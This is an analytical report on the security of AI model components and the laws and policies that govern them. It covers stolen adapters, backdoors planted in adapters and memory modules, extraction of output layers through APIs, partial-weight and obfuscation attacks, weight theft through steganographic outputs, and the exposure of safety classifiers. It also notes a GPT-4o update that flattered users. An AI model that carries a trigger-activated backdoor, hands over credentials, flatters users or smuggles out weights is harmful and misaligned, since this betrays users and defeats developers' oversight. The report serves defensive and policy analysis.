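Testing a fine-tuned model is less reliable if the customer wants to deceive the developer. The customer could train the model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase, which the developer's tests would be unlikely to include. Researchers have built such backdoors into downloadable models, as described below. Whether a customer could do the same through a commercial fine-tuning service depends on which training examples the service accepts.

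### A secret base model

Suppose a thief copies an adapter from a developer's servers but doesn't get the base model. The sizes of A and B reveal the width of the layers they attach to, and the number of matrices shows how many layers the developer adapted. The columns of B show the directions in which the adapter can push a layer's output, but the thief can't tell what those directions mean without the base model.

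The adapter also reveals little about W₀. Because the layer adds the two terms, W₀ could be any matrix of the right size for a given BA. The developer trained BA with W₀ in place, so the adapter may contain indirect traces of the base model, but there is no obvious way to reconstruct W₀ from them.

The thief might try the adapter on a public model instead. This fails at once if the widths differ, because A accepts only vectors of a fixed length. Matching widths aren't enough either, since two models can store the same information in different arrangements, as in the example of rotated internal vectors from Gupta and colleagues. Suppose the public model computes exactly what the secret one does, but its layer receives Qx where the secret model's layer receives x, and returns Rh where the other returns h. Q and R are rotations. The adapter that has the same effect on the public model is then:

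RBAQᵀ, where Qᵀ undoes the rotation Q

If the thief loads BA unchanged, the layer adds BAQx instead of RBAx. When the rotations are unrelated, the result has no useful connection to the intended change. A thief who knew Q and R could convert the adapter, but estimating them would normally require internal values from both models, and the secret model's values are unavailable. Real models also differ by more than rotations, so even a good conversion would be approximate.

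A stolen adapter is more useful if the secret model descends from a public one. If the developer started from public weights and changed them by D, the two layers compute:

secret model with the adapter: (W_public + D)x + BAx

public model with the adapter: W_public x + BAx

The thief lacks only Dx. If the developer's changes were small, both models probably arrange their internal values in much the same way, and the adapter may do on the public model much of what it did on the secret one. The thief can't work out how much from the formula, because small differences can grow from layer to layer. Someone with both models could find out by testing the same adapter on each.

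A small published model from the same family as the closed model would seldom help the thief, because its language model would usually be narrower than the closed one and the stolen adapter wouldn't fit. But the thief could keep the adapter, which would become fully usable if the base model ever leaked.

### Hidden behaviour

People who download adapters from strangers also run a risk, because an attacker can build a backdoor into an adapter and offer the file as a useful addition to a popular model. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a signal chosen by the attacker, called a trigger.

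Merging the adapter into the base model doesn't remove the backdoor. The merged model gives the same outputs as the two separate parts, apart from rounding, so it still responds to the trigger. Merging makes the backdoor harder to notice because no separate adapter file remains. Subtracting the original weights from the merged ones recovers the adapter's change but doesn't show what it does. If a user merges several adapters at once, each changes the values that the others receive, which might weaken a backdoor or leave it intact.

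Help Net Security describes a recent demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's credentials.

Attackers can also confine a backdoor to a small part that belongs to the model from the start. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, did this with the memory module that some new language models have. The module looks up stored vectors in a large table, using the last few tokens of the text as the address, and adds them to the model's internal values. Leaving out a smoothing step, the addition is:

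change to the internal values = α × We

Here e is the vector from the table, W is a learned matrix that converts it into a form the rest of the model can use, and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that controls how much it contributes. The same tokens always retrieve the same entries, so a trigger phrase reliably produces the same e. An attacker can then change the entries, or change W and the gate so the existing entries have a different effect.

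Fogel and colleagues first tested this on a tiny model with 14.2 million parameters, which had to choose one of five tools. The model chose the attacker's tool 96.6% of the time with the trigger and 0.1% of the time without it, and it still got 99.6% of ordinary cases right. Restoring the original memory outputs at the trigger's position cut the attack's success rate to 0.08%. Inserting the altered outputs into a clean model brought the rate back to 96.6%, so in this model the backdoor worked entirely through the memory.

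They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Alibaba model with 176 billion parameters, about 51 billion of them in the memory table. They changed only the 32.8 million parameters that translate and gate the table's contents, or 0.019% of the model, to try to make it give harmful help when a request contained the trigger. They trained a separate version for each of two benchmarks and tested it on requests held back from training, all wrapped in jailbreak text.

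| Model | Trigger | Harmful help, HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful help, AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Absent | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original | Present | 3.5% | 0% |
| Backdoored | Absent | 0.9% | 0% |
| Backdoored | Present | 47.8% | 64.0% |

A language model judged the answers. A person who reviewed all 165 answers from the backdoored model with the trigger present disagreed with two of the judgements. The version trained on AdvBench also worked on HarmBench, where it gave harmful help in 45.0% of cases with the trigger and 2.5% without. With a different trigger phrase, success on HarmBench rose from 47.8% to 67.0%, so the rates depend partly on the arbitrary choice of phrase. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the backdoored model scored 84% and the original 87%, but 100 questions are too few to distinguish a small loss from chance.

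At two bytes per parameter, the altered weights take up about 66 megabytes, roughly the size of a jailbreak adapter. However, the researchers needed the whole model to work out what to change. Their attack shows what someone can do with write access to a small part of the model and read access to the rest. It doesn't show that access to the memory module alone would be enough.

Since Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is public, attackers who want harmful help can already train away the refusals in their own copies. The backdoor is more useful against a copy that someone else runs. A company could download the altered model, find that it refuses harmful requests in every test, and offer it to customers. A customer who knows the phrase could then use it to get harmful help.

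A company could catch this by comparing every part of the file with the developer's original. Checking only the memory table would have missed this attack, because the table never changed. In the Qwen model, the memory parameters are in the same files as the other weights. But the Chinese company DeepSeek designed a similar module, Engram, so that the memory could be a separate download. An attacker could replace that download and leave the main model's files unchanged. Fogel and colleagues built a program that checks every file against a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one, but it can't detect a backdoor that was there before the publisher signed the list.

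Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly advise companies to establish where a model came from before they test its behaviour. A model with an adapter needs two such checks, because a valid signature on the base model is no evidence about an adapter from someone else. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) lists base weights and task-adaptation weights as separate items that a developer can release more or less openly, and a signing scheme could also treat them separately.

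### Likenesses of real people

A jailbreak adapter mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has, while other adapters add ones it lacks. For example, an image generator may be unable to depict a particular private person, but an adapter trained on photographs of her lets anyone who has the generator make pictures of her.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people. They were on two public repositories, mainly Civitai but also Hugging Face. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 each. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

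Most of the variants were LoRA adapters. Making one took as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, which some home computers have. The base models were mainly versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two families of image generators with downloadable weights. After Flux came out in August 2024, the researchers observed people making deepfake variants at a faster rate.

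In a closer analysis of 2,000 variants, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested the women had consented. Many had tags or descriptions pointing to sexual use, although both repositories prohibit this. The researchers inferred gender from names. For ethical reasons, they generated no pictures, so they didn't measure how convincing the results were. They also didn't measure what people did with the downloaded files, and their count leaves out privately shared adapters.

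The availability of a particular file matters much more for these adapters. Anyone with enough photographs of the victim could make a replacement, but a stranger might not have enough, and removing the file would at least deny strangers a ready-made tool. Restricting the base models would no longer help much, because people already have copies.

### Two British offences

A United Kingdom criminal law may apply to an adapter by itself. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", which is a thing made or adapted for "creating, or facilitating the creation of," child sexual abuse (CSA) images. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service.

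An adapter file is information in electronic form. Without a base model, it can't create a picture, but it can facilitate the creation of one, so the offence probably covers an adapter made for this purpose even if its possessor has no base model. This reading rests only on the wording of the Act, which doesn't mention adapters. According to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister Lord Hanson described the government's amendments to the offence in March 2026 as minor drafting changes, so they are weak evidence that Parliament had adapters in mind.

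The government's May 2026 factsheet on the Act refers to AI models that offenders have "optimised", for example by training them on abuse images or on the likeness of a specific child. It mentions a web page that linked to optimised models of 128 named victims. If those models resemble the ones that Hawkins and colleagues counted, many are probably adapters, and a law limited to complete models would not cover them.

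The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the thing for, so its file size and the computing power used to make it are irrelevant. This also protects developers of general-purpose base models, because they didn't make them for the purpose an offender might misuse them for. The government states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

Section 99 of the Act creates a similar offence for tools that make fake intimate images of people. The two offences share a definition of a "thing" but differ in other ways.

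| | Child sexual abuse images (section 72) | Fake intimate images (section 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | The same, except possessing |
| Purpose | The thing was made or adapted for use in creating the images | A reasonable person would consider that the accused acted for this purpose |
| A defence | The accused didn't know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it (not available for making or adapting) | The accused took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
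| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The reasonable-person test could matter for adapters on public repositories. If someone uploads an adapter of a named woman and tags it as pornographic, the tag is evidence of the adapter's purpose. If the description mentions only her name, a prosecutor would have to rely on other circumstances. In October 2026 the Home Office (2026) published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*.

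A repository is exempt from both offences if it stores a user's file without knowing what it is and promptly removes the file or disables access on finding out. It therefore doesn't have to inspect every adapter in advance to stay exempt.

It is unclear whether the child abuse offence has since taken effect. The Act lets ministers choose the starting date for most provisions, and the government's legislation website still listed section 72 as not yet in force in late August. In October, The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) treated the ban as existing law but gave no starting date. Some of the Act's pornography offences took effect on 6 November, according to the law firm PCB Byrne's summary, *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), but those offences concern images and not the tools that make them.

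## How much of a model's weights can be exposed before the rest is at risk?

The risk to the rest of a model depends on which weights are exposed, so no fixed percentage works as a threshold. In one test on a language model with seven billion parameters, attackers who had about 97% of the weights recovered most of the model's abilities when the missing 3% was the last layer, but practically none when it was the first. RAND's definition of weights covers all learnable parameters and doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't settle whether a rule should cover a single layer that leaks through the model's answers, or a compressed copy in which every weight is slightly different.

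### A layer recovered through an API

The output layer calculates its token scores with a single multiplication:

scores = Wh

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary customers of a commercial model could work out its hidden size and much of its output matrix, W, just by sending queries. The hidden size is the length of the hidden vector, h, that reaches the output layer, and W has one row for each token.

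Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden size of two, and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5).

| Word | Row of W (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| tree | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

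The attacker sees only the scores. The third column is twice the first plus the second. Any further prompt would also add a column that is a mixture of the first two, because every possible hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The number of independent columns, called the rank, is therefore two, which is the hidden size.

The attacker can also put the first two columns side by side and use them as a substitute for W. In the substitute, the row for "cat" is (1, 3) instead of (1, 0), and the row for "dog" is (2, 1) instead of (0, 1). In general:

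recovered matrix = WG

G is an unknown square matrix, which here contains the first two hidden vectors. The individual numbers are wrong, but they preserve the relations between words. For example, the row for "fish" is the sum of the rows for "cat" and "dog" in both versions. If a new prompt gives "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 4, the attacker can calculate that "fish" gets 6, "bird" 8 and "tree" −2.

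A real model rounds its numbers, so its columns are never exact combinations of one another. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and measures the size of each, and counted the directions before the size suddenly dropped. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the count was 2,047. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a nominal hidden size of 768, the count was 757 because the model uses only that many dimensions. The same decomposition also gives the recovered matrix.

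More queries can't remove G entirely, because rotating the internal vectors and W together would leave every answer unchanged. In the open model LLaMA 65B, W has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million numbers (0.4% of the model), and G would have about 67 million.

### What the attack cost and what it gave

Commercial services didn't return a score for every token. OpenAI returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to reconstruct the full list of scores. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five models available on 1 January 2024.

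| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the output matrix only for ada and babbage, and did not attempt the other three in order to keep those weights secure. One sentence in the paper says that the full attack worked on all five models, but the results table marks it as not carried out on three. For ada and babbage, the recovered numbers were almost identical to the real ones after the researchers corrected for G. This correction required the real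 weights, which an outsider would not have. The researchers later deleted the data.

The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers only the output layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend it through the non-linear steps before that layer. They saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer, though the hidden size gives a competitor a clue to the model's total size, and the layer's weight matrix might improve other attacks, which they did not test. A rule that treated the loss of any layer as a loss of "the weights" would cover this attack, which cost $12 and did little apparent harm.

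The attack also shows that grey-box access can lead to white-box access. OpenAI's customers had a limited view of the model's scores, which was enough to give them approximate white-box access to one layer.

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One suggested defence was to stop customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still infer the scores by adjusting the bias until a different token scores highest. Removing logit bias altogether would prevent it, but customers have legitimate uses for the feature, such as keeping a model's output to a fixed format.

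The team had known of the method since 2020, according to a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness at about the time the paper came out. When developers decide what their API returns, they are therefore also deciding, possibly without knowing it, how much of the model's output layer to reveal.

### Publishing most layers and hiding a few

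Sometimes a developer exposes most of a model on purpose. For example, a hospital may want to run and fine-tune a language model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building. If the developer doesn't want the hospital to be able to copy the model, it could lock a few layers inside secure hardware and leave the others open.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, tested which layers to lock away. Their attacker knows the model's design and all of the exposed weights, can query the complete model, and can see the vectors that leave the hidden part. The attacker fills the gap with random numbers and then trains on 51,000 of the model's answers until the copy imitates the original. The researchers measured success as follows:

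distillation ratio = copy's score ÷ original's score

The table gives the average ratio over a range of tests, with the hidden share of the parameters in brackets.

| Model | First layer or layers hidden | Last layer hidden | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9% (2.5%) | 77.9% (1.25%) | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% (3.16%) | 86.5% (3.16%) | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% (3.16%) | 73.7% (3.16%) | 22.8% |
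| Phi-2 | 23.9% (6.25%) | 88.9% (3.16%) | 22.4% |

A ratio in the twenties means that the attacker recovered almost nothing. Many of the tests are multiple-choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing, and attackers with none of the weights did equally well. The difference is clearer on tests whose answers are hard to guess. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the copy of Llama2-7B achieved 79% of the original's score when the last layer was missing and zero when the first was missing.

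A theorem in the paper suggests why the first layers matter more. If an attacker reconstructs an early layer slightly wrong, the error passes through all the later layers. In an infinitely deep network with a simplified type of layer, this eventually makes the vectors for all the words in a text point along the same line, so the model can no longer tell the words apart. An error past a certain depth doesn't necessarily have this effect. Because the proof assumes this idealised network, it can't be used to locate that depth in a real model. In experiments, the depth was about the fourteenth of 32 layers in Llama2-7B but right after the first layers in Phi-2, so a rule that protected "the first third" of layers would suit only one of them.

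Hiding part of an early layer isn't enough to protect a model. When Huang and colleagues hid only the smallest matrix in the first layer of Llama2-7B, a copy of the model reached 85% of the original's performance. This fell to 22% when they hid the whole layer. Hiding more than that added little security but made the model harder to customise. With five layers hidden instead of one, the model's accuracy after fine-tuning for mathematics fell from 29% to 21%.

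These results only partly show what an attacker could do with half of a model's layers. In one of the comparison schemes, the attacker had the first six of Llama2-7B's 32 layers and recovered almost nothing, although that scheme also added noise to the model's outputs. With the first 31 layers, the attacker recovered most of the model. A partial copy must become useful somewhere between those two points, and the threshold probably depends on how much training the attacker can do. An attacker who trained on far more than 51,000 answers might also succeed where this attack failed.

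### Filling the gap from a public model

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) gave its attacker a better starting point. It studied models that run on a customer's own device, partly inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that even the device's owner can't look into. Running a whole model there can make it up to 50 times slower, so engineers have proposed hiding only the most sensitive parts.

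The researchers tested five such schemes on small networks that classify pictures. Developers often build these networks by taking a public model and training it further on private data. The attacker therefore started from a public model of the same design, copied in all the exposed weights, and trained the result on the hidden model's answers to a small number of queries. One of the networks, ResNet18, sorts pictures into the 100 categories of a collection called CIFAR-100. The attacker's copies of it had the following accuracy:

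| Part hidden | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% |
| Last layer | 70.1% |
| First four layers | 78.0% |
| The 1% of weights with the largest values, plus some simple operations | 74.8% |
| A random 20% of layers, with the others rescaled | 79.3% |
| Non-linear layers, with the others disguised | 78.5% |
| Everything | 15.4% |

The five schemes gave very little protection. Across 12 combinations of network and image dataset, copies made against them were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies made when everything was hidden, compared with 4.3 times when nothing was hidden.

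Hiding the first layers worked best for Huang and colleagues but was among the weakest choices here. The networks and tasks are very different, and the attacker's starting point probably matters too. Huang and colleagues replaced the missing weights with random numbers, which are far from the originals, whereas the same layers of a related public model may be close to them. For example, Meta also published the base model from which it made Llama 2-Chat, so a thief who lacked the chat model's first layer could try the base model's instead. The result from Huang and colleagues is therefore more reassuring for a developer that trained its model from scratch and published no related model than for one that started from public weights.

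Zhang and colleagues also looked for the smallest share of each network that a developer would have to hide. For AlexNet, another image classifier, they hid layers from the output end backwards until the attacker did no better than against a fully hidden model. They had to hide layers accounting for 100% of the network's computation for two of the image datasets and 39% for the other two. They found no way to predict the necessary share without running the attack.

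The share of parameters exposed is a poor measure of risk by itself. A copy of Llama2-7B missing 3.16% of its parameters can be almost useless or nearly complete, depending on which layer is missing. The share also doesn't show whether a public model can supply the missing layer. And exposing 0.4% of a model is harmless if that part is the output matrix, but may matter a lot if it is the image encoder, whose weights an attacker can use directly to prepare altered pictures. A better measure would be how well an attacker can rebuild or attack the system with the exposed part, at a stated cost.

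Zhang and colleagues propose deciding what to hide before training. In their method, TEESlice, the developer leaves a public model exposed and unchanged, trains small added pieces on the private data, and hides all of those pieces, so the exposed weights contain nothing private. Copies of models protected this way were only 1.23 times as accurate as copies of fully hidden ones, and the method needed less than a tenth of the secure computation that the other schemes needed for similar security. TEESlice protects the added pieces, which resemble an adapter on a public base model, but anyone can still use the public model's existing capabilities.

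### Disguised weights

Some newer schemes for language models expose all the large matrices in a disguised form. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes the general method. The secure hardware transforms each private matrix and passes only the transformed version to the graphics processor, where the device's owner can see it. The graphics processor does the compute-heavy multiplication, and the secure hardware then converts the result to the one the original matrix would have produced.

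Someone who copies the graphics processor's memory gets a file as large as the real one, but most of its numbers are disguised, so how useful it is depends on whether they can undo the disguise. Zhang and colleagues used a public model to recover 95% of the weights disguised by ShadowNet, the scheme in the second-last row of the table above. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists several later schemes and an attack, ArrowMatch, that undoes shuffling and rescaling by comparing the disguised columns with those of a public model. Another scheme, ArrowCloak, adds a further mask to the shuffling and rescaling, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports breaking that too.

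Another scheme in the same list, NNSplitter, changes only about 0.002% of the weights, or 140,000 in a model with seven billion, and keeps their true values in secure hardware. A thief would have the other 99.998% of the true values, but the stolen model is meant not to work. A thief who broke ArrowCloak could start with hardly any true values and end up with a working model. A rule based on the number of correct weights would therefore overstate the risk for NNSplitter and understate it for ArrowCloak.

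### Compressed copies

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, often by storing each weight with fewer bits. Compression of this kind rounds every weight, so few match the original exactly, but the compressed copy can still do the same work. Carlini and colleagues note that companies typically store large production models at four or eight bits per weight. Customers pay for the answers these versions give, so a copy at that precision evidently keeps most of the model's value, and a rule about weights should cover it.

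Compression also makes theft faster. Storing Llama 3.1 405B at four bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks it from 810 gigabytes to about 203. A thief who could smuggle out ten gigabytes a day undetected would need 81 days for the larger file and about 20 for the smaller one.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates how long an attacker would need to steal a model's weights by hiding pieces of them in its ordinary output to accounts the attacker controls. The time depends on the number of accounts, how much hidden data each answer can carry and how heavily people use the service. The paper calculates, without measuring a real theft, that compressing the weights would shorten the theft by several orders of magnitude and make it more likely to succeed. A reduction that large requires much stronger compression than storing each weight in four bits instead of 16.

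The main uncertainty is therefore how much capability survives such strong compression. A thief can tolerate more damage than a company can, because the copy doesn't have to satisfy customers or run quickly, and a thief who wants help with one dangerous task may not care if the model gets worse at unrelated ones. The thief might also repair some of the damage by training the copy on the original's answers, as the attackers above did with missing layers. But if compression destroyed the dangerous skill, the copy would be of little use to that thief, even if it still wrote fluent text. An average score over many tests might not show whether that skill survived.

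Microsoft and NVIDIA's warning about the protections of compressed open models would apply equally to a stolen copy, which might refuse fewer requests than the original.

### The weights of a safety classifier

A safety classifier's weights can help an attacker prepare inputs that the classifier will wrongly let through, although they don't give the attacker the ability to generate dangerous answers. The attacker can prepare and test these inputs on their own computer, where the developer can't see the failed attempts or close the attacker's account.

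*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that open weights raise the success rate of attacks on language models, because attackers can use their knowledge of the weights. The paper doesn't test safety classifiers, but the attacks on image encoders described earlier also relied on knowledge of the weights. As with encoders, the true weights add less if the attacker could do nearly as well with a public substitute.

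Policies don't clearly protect classifiers the way they protect models. Hurel and colleagues treat a safety filter as part of the system, not the model, so a promise to secure "the model's weights" may not cover it. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Meta's specifies who may read or copy a classifier's weights, though the companies may well guard them closely in practice.

There is some reason to treat the two differently. A developer can't take back a stolen language model, but it can replace a leaked classifier on its own servers, and every customer's messages then pass through the new one. However, a replacement trained on the same data may have some of the same weaknesses. Inputs prepared against the old classifier might then get past the new one, much as pictures altered to fool one encoder can fool another.

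The classifier's weights matter most when the language model's weights are well guarded, because an attacker who can reach the language model only through the developer's service has to get past the classifier every time. A thief who has the language model's weights can run it without the classifier, and so gains nothing by stealing the classifier too.

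## Do rules about full weights leave a gap?

Rules about full weights do leave a gap, but it is smaller than the list of attacks suggests. Current rules do little to stop someone from using a public encoder to prepare altered images. Keeping a system's own encoder secret wouldn't stop most of these attackers, because they can use other encoders. A rule for components would make the most difference where a component helps an attacker much more than any public substitute does.

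### Six attacks and four kinds of rule

The table below shows how four kinds of provision apply to six kinds of attack. "Weight security" means duties to guard unreleased weights, as in California's SB 53 and the EU Code. "Deployment safeguards" are the refusals, classifiers and tests that developers promise in their policies. "Incident reporting" is California's requirement to report unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights if someone dies or is injured as a result. "Duties on modifiers" are the EU's one-third rule and Meta's rule that a lightly fine-tuned model keeps the risk threshold of the original.

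"Covered" means that a provision plainly applies to what the attacker does. "Covered indirectly" means that the provision applies only under one reading of the text, or only to part of the attack. These marks are inferences from the wording, not official rulings.

| Attack | Weight security | Deployment safeguards | Incident reporting | Duties on modifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known encoder (a closed system uses a public one) | Not covered: the encoder's weights are already public | Covered indirectly: they may stop a harmful answer, but testers needn't use the encoder | Not covered: the attacker needs no unauthorised access to weights | Not covered: the attacker alters a picture, not a model |
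| Surrogate encoder | Not covered: the attacker uses another model's weights | Covered indirectly: they may stop a harmful answer, but don't check whether a description is right | Not covered: the attacker never touches the target's weights | Not covered: the attacker alters a picture, not a model |
| Adapter on a public base | Not covered: the base model's weights are public | Covered indirectly: Meta tests for further training before release, but can't enforce safeguards on someone else's machine | Not covered: anyone may download the weights | Not covered: an adapter takes far too little compute for the EU rule |
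| Hosted fine-tuning | Covered indirectly: only if breaking the service's terms makes the change unauthorised | Covered: Meta's testers must consider these customers, and the developer can screen data and answers | Covered indirectly: only if the change was unauthorised and caused death or injury | Covered indirectly: Meta's rule applies to its own models, but the EU rule rarely applies |
| Partial extraction (rebuilding a layer from an API's answers) | Covered indirectly: California sets no minimum quantity, but this may not be a "transfer" | Not covered: the queries ask for nothing harmful | Covered indirectly: it may be unauthorised access, but is unlikely to injure anyone | Not covered: the attacker changes nothing |
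| Classifier exposure | Covered indirectly: a developer may guard the classifier as valuable property, but it is usually not part of the frontier model | Covered indirectly: tests show how well the classifier works, not who can copy it | Not covered: its weights are usually not those of a frontier model | Not covered: the attacker only reads the classifier |

"Not covered" doesn't always mean there is a gap. For example, a duty on people who modify models has no reason to apply to someone who only alters a picture. A stronger sign of a gap is that hosted fine-tuning is the only attack that a provision plainly covers. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit group, likewise notes that providers of closed models can more directly monitor and moderate what customers do.

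A developer loses those controls when it publishes a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's built-in safeguards, so resistance to tampering can only make removing them more laborious. The British offences described earlier apply to some adapters by themselves, but only for abuse images and fake intimate images.

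The known encoder and the surrogate encoder have identical marks, which limits what a rule about encoder weights could achieve. If a developer replaced its public encoder with a secret one, an attacker would have to use surrogates, so the rule would help only to the extent that surrogates worked less well than the real encoder.

Whether California's law covers partial extraction depends on how the attacker gets the weights. The law would plainly apply to an intruder who copied one layer from a developer's servers, since that would transfer unreleased weights. It may not apply to someone who calculates the same layer from the model's ordinary answers, because they haven't moved any file.

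### Leaving the weight rule alone

One view is that a rule about full weights doesn't also need to cover a model's components. This is an inference from how companies design their policies, not a particular author's stated position. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, Microsoft checks its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs on a large scale. It rates the risk from each capability as low, medium, high or critical, and chooses safeguards accordingly. An encoder turns pictures into vectors and can't manipulate anyone by itself, so this approach gives little reason to guard it separately.

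The best argument for this view is that developers can repair a running system but can't take back published weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues give an example of each. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download more than three million times a month. On this view, developers should reserve their strictest security for losses they can't reverse. If altered pictures cause an assistant to make errors, the developer can filter pictures or replace the encoder. Common encoders such as SigLIP are also already public, so guarding another copy would protect nothing.

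One objection is that this relies heavily on the safeguards, and none of the provisions in the table requires a developer to test them against an attacker who has the encoder. A text-only classifier can't detect a problem in an image, and training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help if the model mistakes a tank for an ambulance. Repairs also come after the first harm, so fixing an assistant that sent a customer's files to a stranger won't get the files back.

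The argument from public encoders is sound for exact copies of those encoders. It is weaker for an encoder that a developer has trained further in private, since releasing it would give outsiders something they don't already have. It also doesn't settle whether to publish a hardened encoder, because Mei and colleagues used hardened encoders to prepare pictures that worked on other systems.

### Access by kind and by part

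A second view is that rules should distinguish between kinds of access and between parts of a system. Several named sources support some version of this view, but they don't apply it to encoders.

Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three categories and list variables for each component. "Resourcing" covers the hardware and money needed to use a component. Running the language model DeepSeek v3, for example, takes eight processors costing about $256,000 in total, excluding servers. Smaller models trained to imitate its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, can run on a personal computer. "Technical usability" covers the software and skill needed. A chat window lets people without technical training use a model, including those who want to do harm. "Utility" covers what a component is good for, such as the languages and types of input it handles.

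The same variable can be both a benefit and a risk. Someone who runs a model locally keeps their data private and can rely on the model staying the same, but nobody can monitor misuse. Solaiman and colleagues therefore don't combine the variables into a single score. They leave developers and policymakers to decide how much each benefit and risk matters.

The three categories apply differently to an image encoder. The resources needed are small, since a laptop is enough. Usability is lower, because an attacker needs software that calculates how to alter a picture, though someone else could write and share it. Utility depends on which system the attacker wants to fool and how closely its encoder matches. Applying the categories to the encoder alone is an inference, because Solaiman and colleagues list a model's components as its datasets, code and weights, which puts the encoder and the language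 model under the same heading.

Edward Kembery, Ben Bucknall and Morgan Simpson argued in a 2024 position paper that model access should be a key concern in AI governance. According to Hurel and colleagues, the three want developers to give outsiders enough access while managing the risks of getting access wrong. Releasing too little or the wrong information could increase risk, but overly strict rules could "centralise power and stifle critical research". The same trade-off would apply to components. A university laboratory might need a closed model's encoder to test how easily altered pictures fool it, and an attacker could use the same file to make such pictures.

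The most detailed work on this view is the Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published at RUSI in May 2026. They define three access levels for outside evaluators: AL1 (black-box), AL2 (grey-box) and AL3 (white-box). Each level also includes more documentation than the one before.

The matrix then rates types of access against types of risk. A "high" rating means that the access is a main mechanism of the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings for querying a model, reading its internals and changing them are as follows:

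| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction (learning how to build a similar model) | Low | Medium | N/A |
| Model manipulation | N/A | N/A | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
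| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | N/A | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to a model's internals carries the highest risk, because an adversary can use it to alter the model's behaviour directly. They rate querying among the least risky types of access overall, but still rate its jailbreak risk as "high". They therefore reject a simple division between safe black-box access and dangerous white-box access.

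This finding fits the evidence on adapters, because the attackers who trained away a model's refusals or planted a backdoor had to change its weights or add new ones. The finding fits encoder attacks less well, because these combine read access to the encoder with ordinary queries to the finished system. The matrix rates each type of access separately, so it has no entry for this combination. It also has no row for encoders or adapters, though Hurel and colleagues list fine-tuning and changes to safety controls under write access.

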